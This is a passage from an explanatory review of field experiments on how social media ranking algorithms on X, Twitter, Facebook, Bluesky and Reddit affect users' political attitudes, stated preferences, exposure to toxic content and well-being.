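| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts gained more from the algorithm than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, which is unsurprising given how many Democrats were in the sample. The biggest political change was that the algorithmic feed showed fewer than half as many posts from news outlets. Möller considered this especially troubling because people on that feed also saw less material that journalists had checked.

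People who saw the activists' posts could then follow the accounts behind them. After the experiment, 2,387 participants let the researchers look up whom they followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who weren't switched. The increase was largest for conservative activists, at 0.18 standard deviations. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets didn't change significantly.

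These new follows also changed the chronological feed. The "Following" tab shows posts from accounts a user follows, so ranking on the other tab can affect it mainly through new follows. Among people switched to ranking, the share of posts in this tab that came from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher than among people who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points, or an increase of roughly 17% to 100%. The two groups showed no such difference before the experiment, so the new follows are the likely cause.

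When people on the algorithmic feed were switched to the chronological one, they mostly kept following the same accounts. The types of account they followed didn't differ significantly from those followed by people who stayed on "For you". After the switch, they saw more news posts, but the amount of conservative content didn't change significantly. Only 599 participants supplied feed data at that stage, however. Their opinions may have stayed the same because much of the political content they read hadn't changed.

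Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. It might also explain why people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, since leaving removes both the followed accounts and the ranking.

This explanation combines results from different people, because the researchers never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. Nature Asia (2026) claims more than the design supports when it says the effects last "even after algorithmic curation is removed". The chronological tabs show what newly exposed users would have seen if they had returned to the chronological feed on the last day, but some might have unfollowed the activists a month later.

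Another, simpler possibility is that people who have formed an opinion about the war in Ukraine don't drop it just because their feed changes. Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to run in only one direction. They probably arrived at the explanation based on follows after seeing the result, and it needs a separate test.

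### Whether people who choose date order are different

Random assignment makes each of the two comparisons fair, as Möller points out in reply to worries about the sample. People who changed feeds are compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it. But nobody assigned participants to the feed they were using before the study. The 24% on "Following" had switched from the default, and people who do that may react more strongly to ranking than everyone else. If so, the asymmetry would come from a difference between two kinds of user and have little to do with lasting follows.

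The two groups of users differed somewhat. Those on the chronological feed were a year and a half older on average, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to chronological users who resembled the algorithmic users, until the two groups matched on these characteristics. They then reweighted the algorithmic users to match the chronological ones, and the asymmetry remained in both cases.

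The researchers also used each participant's characteristics to predict which feed that person started on. If age, education and news habits explained the asymmetry, people who resembled typical chronological users should have responded differently from the rest, regardless of which feed they actually used. They found no significant difference.

Neither test can account for traits that the survey didn't measure. The paper mentions autonomy and a desire for control, which could easily affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Belén Laspra, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), raises the same limitation but calls the study rigorous. The reweighting makes it less likely that unmeasured traits fully explain the results, but it can't rule that out.

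The objection weakens the finding about follows much less. The 60% rise comes from comparing people who had all started on the chronological feed, so differences between the two kinds of user can't have produced it. Those differences could still limit how widely the finding applies, because the 76% on the default feed might follow new accounts at a different rate.

The people whom the experiment switched to ranking in 2023 weren't necessarily new to it either. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016 and made "For you" the default after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find That X's Algorithm Can Push Users to Lean More Conservative*. Many of the chronological users had probably tried ranking and stopped using it. Celia Díaz Catalán, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the experiment can't show how the algorithm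 would affect someone new to the platform.

Dropouts could also have biased the results. Möller found it striking that people who had to change feeds were "significantly more likely" to leave the study, and suspected that changing was inconvenient. But the difference was small (22.7% left, against 20.9% of the others) and not significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.077). Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under the most and least favorable assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts don't explain the results.

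A better test of persistence would turn the algorithm on for people and later turn it off for a random half of them, preferably over many months. In Stieler's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, the researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says measuring long-term effects would take much larger field experiments, run either with the platforms' cooperation or on independent platforms built for research. He isn't hopeful that the platforms will cooperate.

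The direction of the political effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative content on X at the time. This view fits the popularity of the posts in the ranked feed and the earlier finding that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content before Musk owned it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of engagement from that of an owner's preferences, and Gauthier and colleagues allow that the owner's preferences matter.

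X has also rebuilt its ranking since then. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes a feed that AI mostly fills, using data of unclear origin. The size and direction of the 2023 effects may well be out of date. The finding that the algorithm can influence users through the accounts they follow is likely to hold for longer, since this requires only that a feed recommends accounts and that users can follow them.

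### What a follow can show about preferences

Following an account is a user control and seems more deliberate than liking a post, so the list of accounts a user follows looks like a good way to check whether a ranking algorithm gives people what they want.

The X experiment shows why that check isn't independent. In the chronological tab, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 points, or 60%, higher for people who had been switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. This implies shares of about 24% and 15%. So 9 in every 24 of the conservative accounts' posts in the switched group's chronological tabs, more than a third, were there because of seven weeks on the ranked feed.

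A company might test its algorithm by measuring how well its recommendations match the accounts that users follow. The match could improve over those seven weeks just because users had followed some of the recommended accounts, even if the algorithm had learned nothing about them as people. The test would partly compare the algorithm's recommendations with its own earlier ones. The same problem can arise with an AI assistant that remembers past conversations, since its earlier answers may have influenced what the user asks for now.

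The new follows may still be sincere. Someone who discovers an activist through "For you" and reads every post with interest has found something they like, just as they might have through a friend. Others may have followed on impulse and never looked at their follow list again. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Well-being didn't change, but it's a broad measure, and a person's life satisfaction could stay the same whether their feed got better or worse.

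Ranking affects older follows less. Participants switched to ranking saw far fewer posts from news outlets, but they didn't follow significantly fewer outlets. A developer who knew when and where a user had followed each account could give more weight to accounts the user had found without a recommendation. A holdout group that had never had ranking, like Twitter's, would be better still, though not completely free of ranking's influence.

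Asking people what they want doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The attitudes that moved by 0.12 SD were measured by a survey, and someone whose views on immigration have shifted may also give different answers about which posts they want to see, though the experiment didn't test this. A survey still has an advantage over a list of follows because researchers can choose what to ask about, including posts that the algorithm would have left out.

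## Asking users of Twitter and X about each post and about their values

In February 2023, a few months before the X experiment, Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users a mixture of tweets from their ranked and chronological timelines. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see more like it. Published accounts of the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram don't establish whether users wanted more of the posts they were shown, so the drop in time spent on those platforms is hard to interpret.

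### What users said about each tweet

The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, hiding the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers then fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, left out advertisements and shuffled the two sets together. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets, so a typical participant judged about 18 different tweets. People could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 usable questionnaires.

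Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to the question about seeing similar tweets. With these answers scored as 1, −1 and 0, the average (the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers) was about 0.51 for the chronological tweets and 0.53 for the ranked ones, a difference of 0.06 SD. Among political tweets, the chronological ones scored higher, at about 0.52 compared with 0.47 for the ranked ones (−0.18 SD).

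The overall difference is surprisingly small, given how much more people used Twitter's ranked timeline. Members of the company's chronological holdout saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, and such a small difference in how much people wanted the tweets at the top of their timelines can hardly explain that gap. However, a three-point scale doesn't measure how strongly someone wants a tweet. News of a friend's baby and a mildly funny joke both score 1, so an algorithm that is good at finding the baby news would score little higher for it.

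The ranked tweets also expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents (0.24 SD). In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues reported that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Participants made these judgements, but GPT-4 gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions about the tweets' content.

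After reading the ranked tweets, people reported feeling both happier (0.12 SD) and angrier (0.27 SD). They also felt worse about the other political side (−0.17 SD). The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms tune their algorithms to bring users back and that pleasant feelings should help with that. But people were describing their reaction to a single tweet moments after reading it, and such reactions may not last. The 2020 experiments measured polarization over three months and found no detectable change.

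### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person, the "stated preference" timeline. They ranked the tweets by their scores of 1, 0 or −1, breaking ties at random, and kept the top ten. Nobody scrolled through this timeline, so we know what it contained but not how people would have used it.

The table compares it with the chronological timeline, using figures from Milli and colleagues' supplement. The last column shows a variant that treats hostile tweets differently. All numbers are in standard deviations, and zero means no difference from the chronological timeline.

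| Outcome | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference | Stated preference, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

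Ranking posts by users' stated preferences removed most of the anger that the engagement algorithm had added, although the feed still contained slightly more anger than a chronological one. Ranking this way also made readers much happier.

Much of the calm in the stated-preference timeline came from showing fewer tweets by political opponents. Opponents wrote 11% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline and 16% in the engagement timeline. The stated-preference timeline had the lowest share of the three, and the highest share of tweets from the user's own side. It also had fewer attacks on the user's own side than the engagement timeline, but almost as many on the other side (33% of political tweets, compared with 34%). For example, a Democrat might reject a tweet mocking Democrats but accept an equally rude one about Republicans.

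The variant in the last column subtracts half a point from a hostile tweet's score. A hostile tweet that the user wants scores 0.5, which still ranks above a tweet the user is indifferent to, at 0, so the penalty only affects the ranking of tweets that got the same answer. It still cut the share of political tweets attacking the user's opponents from 33% to 17%, and users wanted the tweets in this timeline just as much. It also avoided the shift towards the user's own side.

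Roughly half of those attacks were therefore chosen at random over other tweets with the same score. A seven-point scale would have produced fewer ties and might have shown that users did prefer the attacks. But the answers users gave left much of the ranking undecided, and the researchers settled it by choosing to penalize hostility. X's engineers make a similar choice when they decide how many likes a reply should count as.

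The small pool of tweets limits what we can conclude about how much people want to see opposing views. The stated-preference timeline had ten places and a pool of about 18 tweets, so it could drop only about eight. The engagement algorithm had also picked around half of the pool, so many of the tweets from the other side may have been angry ones. Someone who rejects those might welcome a polite argument from the same side. A platform can choose from far more posts, and Milli and colleagues say ranking by stated preference might work differently there.

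Their sample was also young and leaned heavily to the left: 77% were Democrats or closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

### Why race and party gave different results

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that Facebook's News Feed favoured posts from people of the user's own race more than the user's ratings did.

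Their 662 American participants shared their screens on Zoom while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. Participants rated the posts that came from people, rather than companies, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to" see). The interviewer noted each poster's apparent race, and neither the interviewers nor the participants knew why. For 104 of the participants, the interviewers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. In that group, people of the participant's own race had written:

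- 44.7% of the ten posts they rated highest
- 50.5% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed them
- 59.9% of the last ten posts they had interacted with

Among posts with the same rating, Facebook placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher in the full sample. A second study, of 200 people in India, compared Hindus and Muslims and found a similar gap of 1.11 places.

Milli and colleagues describe this as evidence that ranking by stated preference reduces exposure to one's own group. That is a reasonable inference from the ratings, but Agan and colleagues never re-ranked anyone's feed.

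Agan and colleagues think haste explains the gap. People scroll through posts quickly, biases affect their quick choices, and the algorithm learns from those choices. Facebook's friend suggestions, which rely on slower decisions, showed no detectable bias. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films that strangers had recommended. They favoured recommendations from people of their own race and gender by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and by 1.4 points when they had plenty of time.

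A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't repeat that pattern. The preference was 0.5 points when participants were rushed and 0.8 points when they weren't, and neither figure was statistically significant. Algorithms trained on the rushed choices showed more bias in both experiments, but the evidence that rushing makes people themselves more biased is mixed.

If haste is at least part of the explanation, the Facebook and Twitter results are consistent. People who have time to think may drop a bias they don't endorse but keep one they do. Few users would defend seeing less of a friend because that friend is Black, and participants gave very similar ratings to posts from people of their own race and of other races. Many people would defend skipping posts from a party they believe is wrong, and Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly a deliberate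 preference.

The posts also differed. The Facebook participants rated posts from people they had already chosen as friends, whereas some of the tweets came from strangers selected by the algorithm. People may also be more willing to admit disliking a party than disliking a race. Agan and colleagues doubt that participants hid racial preferences, because none of the 50 they asked guessed that the study was about race, and hiding a bias would mean keeping a running tally over 60 posts. This is a good argument against careful concealment, but a weaker one against the possibility that some participants were just a little generous whenever a friend of another race appeared.

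### Choosing news for somebody else

People may also answer differently when they judge a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, and their feeds didn't favour one political side any more than an engagement ranking did.

The participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

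We can't infer from this study how common such a gap is, because the researchers deliberately kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given that kind of post at most one coin. They turned away four people who showed no gap. The instructions also encouraged a gap, since participants were asked for instinctive reactions against a visible timer in the first task and about an ideal in the second.

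In the interviews, each participant chose one of three characters: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They picked and ordered posts for that character from a set of 15, explaining their reasons aloud. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by total engagement. The participants' feeds put more reliable sources near the top and resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their mix of left-wing and right-wing sources was about as balanced as in the engagement ranking.

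One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the character wouldn't keep getting one kind of content. Users can't easily express that wish by rating posts one at a time. A user might say no to every post from the other party and still prefer a feed that includes a few of them, but the item-level survey on Twitter would record only the refusals.

But the participants were also choosing for someone else, and people may choose a more balanced set of posts for others than they would accept themselves. The researchers had also selected the 15 posts to cover both sides, which made balance easy to achieve. The study had only 20 participants, so it suggests why the Twitter result might not hold everywhere but is weak evidence against that result.

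Four participants produced a ranking close to the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable.

### What people value and what X amplifies

Researchers can also ask people what matters to them in life, without mentioning posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared such answers from 715 American X users with their feeds in September and October 2024. They recruited the sample to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

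The researchers used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension saved each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. Looking only at posts from accounts the person followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach "For You", an effect they call *amplification*.

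The researchers then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the algorithm's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers made the same comparison for the posts available to each user and for the posts users liked, reposted or replied to in the next 24 hours.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
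|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Amplification by X's algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification as users perceived it | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick posts that fitted those values less well. The average correlation between how much a user cared about a value and how much the algorithm amplified it was −0.150. Roughly, this means that given two random values, the algorithm would favour the one the user cared less about around 55% of the time. The tendency was weak, though users thought slightly more often than not that the algorithm favoured their values.

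The conflict is much clearer for Democrats. X amplified posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the algorithm's choices were more or less unrelated to Republicans' values.

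Likes and reposts tended to match users' stated values, so engagement in general can't be the problem. Replies were the exception, presumably because people often reply to argue. The figures for likes and reposts don't support the claim in Stanford's article *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies pull the algorithm away from users' values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but according to Twitter's 2023 documentation, a predicted reply got up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. (NYU's center relayed a reading of the code that implied 54 times, but the researchers cite the company's own page.) If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight, since 0.068 × 27 = 1.84 and everything else adds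 up to 0.93. A user who replied angrily to a post would then see more posts likely to provoke angry replies, and replying to those would bring still more.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65, divided between two parties. Nobody experimentally changed the weight on replies, and Epstein and colleagues say future work needs to test the mechanism causally and with more data.

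Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support when he responded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, and that the algorithm no longer favoured replies in the old way. He gave no data. In the weights X published that August, a predicted reply still counted for as much as ten predicted likes.

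Even if the loop is real, a feed that doesn't match someone's values may still show them what they want. A person who puts caring above everything else may use X to follow football. Another may think that arguing with political opponents is a duty and be glad to find them. Asking people which values they want to see in a feed tests this more directly. Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted to see in their own X feeds, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with X's engagement ranking. By this measure, X's ranking fitted their wishes no better or worse than a random order would.

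### Fatigue, self-image and the wish for agreement

Survey answers also have problems. The Twitter participants had to give at least ten answers about each tweet, or around 180 in half an hour, for $10. Milli and colleagues excluded the 15% or so of completed questionnaires that failed an attention check, but some of the remaining participants were probably tired. Because the tweets came in random order, careless answers would have affected both timelines about equally and shrunk the measured differences between them. The true differences may therefore be somewhat larger than the reported ones.

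People may say they want fact-checks and calm discussion because they would like to be the kind of person who does. The young adults chose for an imaginary character partly to reduce this bias, but they still had to explain their choices to a researcher on Zoom, which might have pushed them toward the responsible option. Hiding the purpose of a study, as Agan and colleagues did, works better for studying race than quality, because participants can see that one post is a conspiracy theory and another comes from a science magazine.

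Shorter questionnaires and more private answers could in principle reduce both problems. The wish for agreement is harder to deal with because it may be sincere. A user who wants fewer tweets from the other party, and doesn't mind attacks on it, is answering accurately when they say so. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on people's values could also turn into "value echo chambers", although he suspects that many people do care about seeing a diverse set of views. In that case, developers would learn more by asking about the whole feed as well as about single posts. Developers of AI assistants face the same problem with sycophancy when a user sincerely prefers the answer that agrees with them.

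## Feeds built to researchers' objectives on Bluesky, Facebook, X and Reddit

Researchers can also rank a feed by a goal of their own, such as reducing hostility between political parties, instead of by what users click or say they want. Three field experiments published in 2026 took this approach. Two of the teams argue that platforms can make feeds healthier without necessarily losing engagement, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. The largest experiment found very small effects and slightly worse user experiences, and another required participants to keep using the site.

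### How outsiders can change a feed

On Bluesky, anyone can build a custom feed. A developer's server reads the public stream of posts, ranks them by any rule the developer chooses and sends the result to subscribers. Researchers who build a feed this way know exactly how it ranks posts.

Facebook, X and Reddit don't let researchers supply their own feeds, so researchers use a browser extension. When a participant opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts the platform sends and passes their text to the researchers' server. The server can reorder, remove or add posts before the participant sees them. The platform's own algorithm still supplies most of the posts.

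Browser extensions don't change feeds in phone apps, so participants who also scrolled on their phones saw the ordinary feed there. Makin reports in *Scientific American* that the developers of a similar tool found apps technically harder to modify.

### Limiting extreme accounts on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users in the United States who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

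- The engagement-based feed favoured popular posts and posts similar to those the user had engaged with before.
- The chronological feed drew on posts from across Bluesky, not just from accounts the user followed.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also started from predicted engagement. It then lowered posts on political and social issues if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and raised constructive ones.

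The adjustment in the third feed could be mild. In a pilot, the researchers took the natural logarithm of a post's likes and multiplied it by a factor between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes then scored the same as a purely constructive post with about 690. Even so, the share of toxic posts in the top 250 fell from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to their 2.9% share of all posts sampled.

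In the main experiment, the engagement-based feed showed more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, an announcement from Brady's university, Northwestern, puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may describe outrage alone. Posts from outside a user's network were more toxic than those from inside it, with the toxic share peaking at 15.8% and 10.0% respectively.

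The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, as intended. But it contained slightly less of the constructive discussion it was supposed to promote. One reason is that very frequent posters wrote more constructive posts as well as more toxic ones, so limiting these posters removed some of both.

Before the election, people on the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts than people on the chronological feed, but their estimates of the toxic share were 3.75 points lower. After the election, the difference was no longer significant. People on the engagement-based feed also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale both before and after the election. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that users see others pushing back against toxic posts and conclude that their network disapproves. The researchers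 had expected people on the engagement-based feed to overestimate both how common toxic political posts were and how acceptable other users found them.

People on all three feeds overestimated the toxic share by around 30 points on the researchers' measure, so the choice of feed explains little of that error. People on the engagement-based feed did, as predicted, think their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election.

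Participants' own posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly between feeds. But the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so this result is little evidence about whether a calmer feed would lose users. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new feed did not lose people to boredom, but this design can't establish that. Among people who had logged in to their assigned feed, 17.2% dropped out of the diversified group, 19.7% of the engagement-based group and 21.8% of the chronological group. These differences are only weak evidence about retention because they could easily be due to chance (P = 0.127).

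The enjoyment ratings are more useful because they are stated judgements about a whole feed, made after weeks of use, which is the kind of evidence one would want about the 2020 chronological feeds. Each week, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". After the election, people on the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more than people on the engagement-based feed did. However, Brady and colleagues list enjoyment among their exploratory outcomes, and Northwestern University reports the advantage only for the weeks after the election, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

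### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose two of the algorithms themselves, and a panel of academic judges helped select the other three from a competition.

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software rated them high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
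- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable and interesting.
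- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. They analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January, though dropout didn't differ detectably between the groups. The three rankers that added posts started on Facebook on 21 October, so people had used them there for about twelve weeks by the final survey.

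The researchers had planned in advance to pool the five rankers and compare them with the platforms' usual feeds.

| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankers |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| General trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
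| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence didn't change detectably.

Stray and colleagues point out that the warmth gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly growth is small. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, and partly because they felt warmer towards the other one.

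The result could also be due to chance. The researchers had ten primary outcomes, and if none had really changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). But the estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarization, and other experiments have found similar effects. In one that reordered hostile political posts on X, feelings towards the other party changed within days, according to Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Stray and colleagues put the change at 2.1 points.

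The effect is therefore most likely real but small. That is consistent with what Nyhan and colleagues found on Facebook in 2020, because their experiment could have missed an effect four times as large.

Two rankers reduced polarization significantly on their own: *Add News* (−0.044 SD) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (−0.042 SD). The experience index fell by 0.068 SD with *Add News* and by 0.064 SD with *Challenging Stereotypes*, but did not fall significantly with *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting, and that inserted posts may have displaced ones users valued.

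The index combines four questions about the previous two weeks. Two are about good experiences (a meaningful connection, or learning something useful) and two are about bad ones (something that affected the user negatively, or content they considered bad for the world). The paper's abstract describes the change as an increase in negative experiences, but fewer good experiences would also lower the index.

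### Hiding toxic posts altogether

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that removing hostile posts worsened people's mental health.

The researchers' browser extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit that software predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. One control group's feed was unchanged. For a second control group, the extension hid a similar number of posts at random, to separate the effect of removing toxic posts from that of removing posts in general. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

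After six weeks, people with the filter scored 0.15 SD higher on an index of anxiety and depression symptoms (P = 0.003), based on questionnaires that doctors use for screening. Before the experiment, about 31% of participants had scored above the cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one questionnaire, and the filter raised that share by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect.

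Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. If a rude post about the election comes from a cousin, hiding it also hides what the cousin cares about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from people they knew. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than friendships. The loneliness result comes from fewer people, because the researchers added those questions only after the first of the experiment's two rounds.

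It is worth waiting for a replication, because the main analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The effect is also surprisingly large. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 SD, so hiding about one post in thirteen would have harmed well-being more than quitting Facebook improved it. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, but two of their rankers only reordered posts, so users could still find the toxic ones further down the feed.

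This experiment didn't measure whether the filter changed how much people used the sites, because the researchers had no record of how much people had used them before. They refer readers instead to the earlier toxicity-filter experiment, in which people spent less time on the filtered sites.

### Whether healthier ranking costs engagement

Stray and colleagues found that, on average, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. For someone who uses Facebook on a computer for 20 minutes a day (an invented figure), 22 seconds is about 2%, far below the 20% drop with the chronological feed in 2020. The drops on Facebook and Reddit were small, but because of them the results support a more limited claim than the paper's full title, which ends with "without Sacrificing Engagement".

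The benefit was also small, but Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall further if a platform applied such a ranker to everyone, including on phones, because friends would share calmer posts and popular accounts would adapt. They may be right, but a ranker that covered all of a person's use could also increase the loss of time on Facebook. An experiment that changes only desktop feeds for scattered volunteers can't show whether the benefit or the loss would grow faster.

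Four of the five rankers appeared to increase time on X, which is the most interesting result for companies. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available compromise between business and social goals, so an outsider can sometimes improve on both. But a well-meant ranker doesn't always increase time on X, since *Diverse Approval* significantly reduced it.

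More time on X may not mean that people liked the feed more, either. They may have scrolled longer looking for something interesting, as Facebook's users did in 2018, especially with rankers that lowered people's ratings of their experiences. Some participants may also have switched between phones and computers, which the extension couldn't record.

The results for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* best support the optimistic view. It reduced polarization without significantly lowering the experience index, and time on X appeared to rise. On Bluesky, users rated the diversified feed, which also demoted toxic posts without banning them, as more enjoyable than the engagement-based feed. Moderately demoting toxic posts looks more promising than hiding them or inserting posts meant to improve users, though nobody has yet shown that it keeps people using a platform for years.

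### Who should choose the goal

Participants agreed to take part in these experiments, but they didn't choose the goals of their feeds, even when the researchers used participants' stated views to select posts. For the *Challenging Stereotypes* ranker, for example, the researchers used people's survey answers on nine political issues to find some of the posts, including posts a user would probably disagree with from sources the user usually agreed with.

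Critics could call this paternalism, because it replaces what people want with what experts think is good for them or for society. Someone who believes that a party is dangerous may dislike it for carefully considered reasons, and may not want a feed designed to make them like it more. When Milli and colleagues penalized hostile tweets, they used the penalty only to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally. The rankers here could demote a hostile post even if the user would have asked to see it.

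Stray and colleagues acknowledge that trying to shift political attitudes raises serious ethical questions. They say they want to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it or enforce agreement. Many people would accept that goal, but it is still one that researchers chose. The two *Bridging* rankers used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped to fund the tests of both rankers.

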